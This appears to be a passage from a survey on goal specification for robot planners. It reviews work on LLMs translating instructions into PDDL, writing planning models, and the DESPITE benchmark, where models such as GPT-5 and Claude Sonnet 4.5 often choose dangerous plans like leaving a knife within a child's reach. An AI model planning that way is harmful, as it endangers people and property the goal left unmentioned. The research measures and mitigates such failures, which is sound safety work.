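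In vocabulary expansion, the person's labelling work depends on how many concepts are missing, not on how many the model already has. In domain concretization, the computer does most of the added work. The rover tests needed at most six demonstrations even with three predicates missing, though a perfect planner produced those demonstrations. The descriptions from Verma and colleagues' method get harder to read as predicates are added, because each new predicate can appear in the preconditions or effects of every capability. A description that is clear with seven predicates may be unreadable with several hundred.

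All of these methods have the most trouble when the model's prediction is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that the vase will survive the direct route, the robot won't ask permission to break it, an explanation of the model won't mention the damage, and the calculated divergence will be 0. Demonstrations help only if the teacher's prediction is more accurate than the model's. A teacher who shares the robot's mistake will demonstrate the direct route, and the robot will have no reason to revise anything until somebody compares its prediction with the broken vase.

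## Relying on language models to supply common sense

Most of the methods in the previous section need somebody to notice what matters when answering a question, labelling examples or rearranging the room. Language models learn from text that often mentions vases, knives and children, so a language model might fill in what the goal specifier left unsaid. People who expect a planner to understand them the way a colleague does could then keep stating their goals as they do now.

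A language model could help at three points. It could translate the instruction "go to the desk" into a formal goal and add vase-intact. It could write the planning model and include the vase in it. Or it could choose the actions itself and send the robot around the vase. Tests of translation and model-writing mostly measure whether a language model reproduces the contents of a description, so the best evidence about whether it can infer unstated wishes comes from tests of planning.

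### Translating an instruction into a formal goal

Suppose blocks A, B and C form a tower with A at the top and C on the table. Somebody asks a robot to turn the tower upside down, and a language model translates the request into a goal. Here are five goals it might write:

| Goal | Shortest plan | Result | What the person asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {on(C, B), on(B, A)} | 6 actions | C on B on A | Yes |
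| {on(C, B), on(B, A), on-table(A)} | 6 actions | C on B on A | Yes |
| {on(C, B)} | 6 actions | C on B, with A either underneath or left to one side | Only by luck |
| {on(A, B), on(B, C)} | 0 actions | The tower stays as it was | No |
| {on(A, B), on(B, A)} | None exists | – | No |

All five goals would parse as PDDL, and a planner would reject only the last. The fourth describes the tower as it already stands, so the empty plan achieves it.

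*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that planners reliably expose errors such as undeclared objects and missing initial facts when these errors make a problem invalid or unsolvable. Planners can't expose an omission from the goal, because every plan that achieves the full goal also achieves whatever part the translator kept, so a solvable problem stays solvable. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) warns that a language model may weaken goals or leave out constraints and still produce a problem that a planner can solve.

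#### Comparing the goal with a reference

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) compares each generated problem with a correct one to detect such errors. Its program first adds to each goal every fluent that is true in all reachable states satisfying that goal. In the tower example, this adds on-table(A) to the first goal, which makes it identical to the second. The program then looks for a way to pair the objects in the two problems so that the initial states and the completed goals match.

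Of the PDDL problems GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. A smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, did best after extra training on the task, with 34.2% correct. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) still cites these two accuracy figures for translation into PDDL.

The results from Zuo and colleagues are a poor guide to how often a current language model misunderstands a goal. The models they tested are old, and had to write the list of objects and the initial state as well as the goal. Many of the errors also had little to do with meaning. For example, the models often declared types for objects in domains that have no types, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error.

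Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested a system that can correct its own mistakes. A language model writes a planning problem from an English description, and programs check that the problem parses, fits the domain and has a valid plan. A second call to a language model looks for differences from the description. If any check fails, the first model gets the feedback and tries again, up to three attempts in all. In the main experiments, which used GPT-4.1-mini, the system often accepted its own problems, while agreement with the reference varied more, especially in domains with time or numerical quantities. Extra runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 followed the same pattern.

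Some of that disagreement may be harmless. For domains outside Planetarium, Rosa and colleagues compare only the facts each problem lists, so adding on-table(A) to the tower goal would count as a mismatch. But the system's approval isn't strong evidence either, because in the main experiments the same language model wrote the problem and judged it. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) similarly points out that a judge that can't solve a planning task may not recognise a wrong plan.

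#### Wishes the model can't express

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested the translation of goals alone. They collected 90 goals from employees of a company that uses planners to test video games. People with no experience of PDDL wrote more than half of the goals, without seeing the planning models. By design, the planning models could express only 45 of them.

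For the other 45, the right response is to say that the goal can't be expressed. Suppose someone using the two-fluent desk model asks the robot to reach the desk without breaking the vase. A translator that returns {at-desk} omits the condition about the vase, and the person may not find out until the vase breaks.

Six language models from 2025 handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly. Each wrongly wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 wishes that could not be expressed as one. An earlier prompt produced many more of these errors, and Balyo and colleagues reduced them by adding examples of why a goal might be impossible to express. A less careful prompt would probably produce worse results.

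This is encouraging for a person whose model lacks a fluent, because the translator can report that it is missing, but only if the person mentions what the fluent would describe, such as the vase.

#### Why a literal translation scores best

If the person says only "go to the desk", the reference goal in a benchmark would be {at-desk}. A translator that sensibly added vase-intact would fail Planetarium's comparison, because the reference goal allows a broken vase and the translator's goal does not. Balyo and colleagues prompt the language model to write goals with as few predicates as necessary. In the system Rosa and colleagues tested, the judge must base its objections on explicit evidence, so it would have no grounds for requiring vase-intact.

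High scores on these tests therefore show that a language model can accurately pass on an incomplete goal. A translator that guessed more freely might protect the vase, but it could also add conditions nobody wanted. In Sikes and Sreedharan's experiment, Gemma and Qwen added unwanted conditions more often after asking questions.

### Writing the planning model

Anyone who writes a planning model has to decide what to leave out. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), a language model receives a detailed domain and a purpose, and writes a simpler domain for that purpose. Human experts then check, among other things, whether the language model removed the unnecessary details. A vase could easily count as an unnecessary detail if the purpose is to reach a desk.

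Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM-V*, let a language model write both the goal and the descriptions of the actions, then correct the descriptions through experience. The input is an instruction, images of the surroundings, and the names of the actions and the kinds of objects they take. The system works as follows:

1. It writes the objects, the initial state and the goal. The goal doesn't change after this.
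2. It proposes a plan and carries it out.
3. If an action fails or the plan ends without reaching the goal, a language model suggests a cause.
4. It revises the preconditions and effects, or corrects the list of objects and the initial state.
5. It repeats this until an ordinary planner finds a plan that reaches the goal when carried out.

The corrections made a large difference. Zhu and colleagues compared the generated action descriptions with the true ones on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks. They used the F1 score, which falls when a description lacks true conditions or includes false ones. Descriptions that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote in one attempt scored 71 and 76 out of 100, but none of the plans made from them succeeded. PSALM-V scored 91, and 74% of its plans succeeded. One wrong precondition can spoil every plan that needs the action, so a mostly correct description can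 still be useless.

But nothing prompts PSALM-V to correct a wrong effect that doesn't keep it from reaching its goal. In the desk errand, suppose it writes the goal {at-desk} and models the action drive-direct as leaving the vase intact. The robot takes the direct route, breaks the vase and reaches the desk. No action has failed and the goal is true, so the procedure ends with the mistake still in the model.

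#### One author for the model and the goal

When one person wrote both the model and the goal, the two usually fitted each other. A language model that writes both can restore this fit, but the fit doesn't guarantee a good result. In each row of this table, the goal is reasonable for the model that goes with it:

| What the language model assumes | What its model contains | Its goal | What happens |
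|---|---|---|---|
| Only the robot's position matters | No vase | {at-desk} | The robot breaks the vase, which the model doesn't predict |
| The direct route misses the vase | A vase that survives the direct route | {at-desk, vase-intact} | The robot breaks the vase, although the model predicts it will survive |
| The direct route breaks the vase, and the person wants it whole | The true effects | {at-desk, vase-intact} | The robot takes the detour, as the person wanted |
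| The same, but this is an emergency and the person needs the robot at once | The true effects | {at-desk, vase-intact} | The robot takes the detour and arrives late |

In the first two rows, the model doesn't match the room, and in the last row, the goal doesn't suit the person. Comparing the model with the goal can't reveal either problem, because both contain the same assumption. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes the more general difficulty as circular, since checking a formal specification requires another formalization that is already correct.

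Running the plan in an independent simulator, as the *PDDLCoder* benchmark does, can reveal that a model describes the world incorrectly, but not that the goal leaves out something the user wanted. Another language model wrote most of the benchmark's English problem descriptions, with instructions to preserve the goal of an existing PDDL problem, so the descriptions include the whole goal that the simulator checks.

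In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025), an engineer writes the planning model by hand, and a language model writes the goal and helps with the planning. On ten tasks with a real four-legged robot, this system had a 100% success rate, compared with 50% for a language model alone and 30% for a symbolic planner alone.

Byrd and colleagues argue that a language model's common sense can mislead it about a robot that differs from conventional designs. An engineer who knows the robot can write its limits into the planner's model, so that the planner can reject actions the robot can't carry out. But the planner won't reject an action that breaks a vase if the vase is missing from both its model and its goal.

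### Planning around dangers nobody mentioned

A language model that chooses the actions itself can act on common sense without first turning it into a goal. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, measured how often this works. Their benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 tasks in which a robot can reach its goal either safely or dangerously.

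In the main example, someone tells a robot to put down a knife and adds that a child is nearby. The robot could leave the knife on the table, where the child can reach it, or open a drawer, put the knife inside and close the drawer. Both plans satisfy the stated goal. The instruction itself is harmless, so a test that looked only for harmful instructions would not detect the danger.

#### A hidden danger counter

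Each task includes a counter d, which starts at 0. A dangerous action a has a danger condition cₐ and adds δₐ to the counter when that condition is true:

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δₐ if cₐ is true just before the action, and dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Putting the knife on the table has the danger condition child-near(table). This is a conditional effect, so the action is harmless when no child is near. A plan counts as safe if it reaches the goal and the counter is still 0 at the end. A program checks this, so the verdict doesn't depend on another language model.

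Zhang, Qu and colleagues give the language model being tested the goal, the actions with their ordinary effects, and the initial state, which includes a child near the table. They withhold the counter and the danger conditions, so the model has to infer that a knife within a child's reach is dangerous.

In a typical task, the safe plan takes one more action than the dangerous one. A classical planner that had the same information and preferred short plans would therefore usually choose the dangerous plan. Compared with that planner, a language model that avoids half of the dangers is already useful.

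#### Results for 23 language models

The main comparison uses 1,044 tasks that were difficult for a separate set of seven language models. The failure rates therefore don't estimate how often a robot would cause harm on ordinary errands. This table shows seven of the 23 models. Its last column covers all plans, including those that don't work.

| Language model | Tasks with a working plan | Working plans that are safe | All plans that avoid danger |
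|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 41.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 0% | 41.4% |

GPT-5 could plan almost every task, but nearly one in five of its working plans was dangerous. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's working plans were dangerous.

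Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced a dangerous plan for 28.3% of tasks according to the paper's abstract, and 28.7% according to its main text. The detailed results support the lower figure. The model found a working plan for 99.6% of tasks, and 71.5% of those plans were safe, which leaves about 28.3% of tasks with a working but dangerous plan. The higher figure appears to include the 0.4% of tasks for which the model found no working plan.

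#### Does danger avoidance improve with size?

Zhang, Qu and colleagues also compared 18 open models ranging from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each tenfold increase in size, the share of tasks with a working plan rose by 26.8 percentage points on average. The share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they worked, rose by only 4.5 points and was between 38% and 57% for all 18 models. They conclude that larger models complete more tasks safely mainly because they plan better, not because they recognise more dangers.

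The researchers' program judges a plan that doesn't work by making each action's preconditions true before running the action and skipping any action that the domain doesn't define. An empty plan would therefore count as avoiding danger. Some of the small models' scores may reflect plans that do very little, which would hide a real improvement as models get larger. The researchers inspected 50 plans by hand and agreed with the program every time, but the measure still can't distinguish a cautious plan from an inactive one.

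Among working plans, the safe share rose from 29% for Llama 3.1 8B to 41% for Llama 3.1 405B. This comparison is also imperfect, because the smaller model produced only about 40 working plans, probably for the easier tasks. There is good evidence that danger avoidance lags behind planning, but weaker evidence that it hardly improves.

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably make language models avoid danger in their plans. It raised DeepSeek V3.2 Exp's share of working plans from 51.4% to 99.3%, but its danger avoidance only from 46.4% to 56.9%. The three models with danger avoidance above 70% all combine reasoning with proprietary training, and their makers haven't published enough detail to show why they did better.

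#### Vases, social norms and irrelevant actions

The language models did worse when the danger was to surrounding objects or the environment. In the full benchmark, at least one of seven models produced an unsafe plan for 74.1% of these tasks, compared with 65.2% of tasks that endangered a person. Zhang, Qu and colleagues explain that harm to objects or the environment usually falls on something the goal doesn't involve, as when a robot knocks over a neighbouring object. The vase in the desk errand is an example.

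Breaches of privacy and social norms were also hard to recognise. GPT-5 completed 86.9% of tasks with physical dangers safely, but only 63.5% of those with social dangers. In one example, a delivery robot interrupts a church service when it should have waited.

In another experiment, researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks. GPT-5-mini still found working plans almost every time, but the share of tasks it completed safely fell by 22.9 percentage points. This result is relevant to learned models with large vocabularies, because a long list of irrelevant actions may make a language model less likely to notice a fact that affects safety.

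#### What DESPITE leaves open

Every task has a correct planning model with a readable fluent for the fact that makes the situation dangerous, such as a child being near the table. A learned model may have no fluent for that fact, or only a numbered bit. *GenePlan* (2026) reports that a language model is much worse at producing working solutions when meaningful names are removed from PDDL. A language model could hardly infer from "z36 is true" that a child is near the table.

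Zhang, Qu and colleagues used the proprietary models in November 2025, so the percentages don't cover newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The language models they tested planned alone, and a system that combines one with a symbolic planner could behave differently.

One such system could have a language model write the danger conditions into the planning model, so that an ordinary planner could avoid them. DESPITE gives some idea of how difficult this is. DeepSeek V3.1 drafted 33,728 tasks with danger conditions for it, based on household planning benchmarks, a database of social norms and hospital injury records. Automatic checks rejected 46% of the drafts, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the rest. Not every rejection reflected a mistake about danger, since some of the rejected tasks had implausible settings, but a person would still need to review what the language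 model wrote.

### Learning safety rules from warnings

A language model that misses a danger at first might learn from a warning. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tests this with a method called EPO-Safe, which doesn't retrain the model. Everything it learns goes into a short list of written rules:

1. The language model receives a description of the environment and the current rules. At first there is only one, to reach the target efficiently.
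2. It plans three attempts, and a simulator runs them.
3. A monitor marks each dangerous step with a single bit, without explaining what was wrong.
4. The language model compares the attempts and rewrites the rules, using ten at most.

Gallego repeats this for three rounds. Each round starts afresh, with only the rules carried over.

One test is a small grid in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box straight down into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. This route has a visible score of 45 and a hidden score, which counts the damage, of 35. Pushing the box sideways scores 43 on both. After one round, the rules listed entering the box's square from the north as dangerous and from the west as safe. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median hidden score was 43, compared with 35 for a version that never received warnings.

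With Claude, the median number of warnings in the last round was zero in all five grids. This slightly overstates the improvement, because in one grid the language model was already safe without any learning. In another, where a supervisor is sometimes absent, the hidden score is 41 in the text, but Claude's median over three repetitions is 25 in the results table. EPO-Safe also removed all warnings in five written scenarios, including a database migration.

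#### What EPO-Safe needs

Somebody has to supply the monitor, and Gallego argues that this is easier than writing the rules, because a reviewer can see that a push caused damage without being able to explain how the damage depends on the push's direction. But a monitor will miss a broken vase if nobody designed it to detect one.

False alarms did limited harm. When the monitor wrongly flagged half of the harmless steps as dangerous, the hidden score fell by 15% on average. Most of that drop came from the grid with the absent supervisor, where the score fell by 59%. Gallego expects missed dangers to be worse and leaves them to future work.

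One of Gallego's comparisons already resembles a monitor that misses every danger. The version without warnings received the message "No safety warnings" after every attempt, even a dangerous one. In a racing grid, this version with Claude switched from a safe route with a hidden score of 20 to one that scored −10. Gallego takes this as proof that reflecting on the visible score alone makes behaviour less safe, but the false reassurance may also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

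The language model also needs a detailed description of how the environment works. When the descriptions were minimal, it failed to propose other routes, even with the warnings. It can also learn only about failures that have already happened, so a robot would need a simulator or an expendable vase to learn from.

In the desk errand, the robot would get a warning on the direct route and none on the detour. If the description mentions the vase, the language model could write a rule against hitting vases, which would also be useful in other rooms and which a person could read and correct. If the description comes from the two-fluent model, the language model can at most write a rule against the direct route, which the robot would keep following after somebody had moved the vase.
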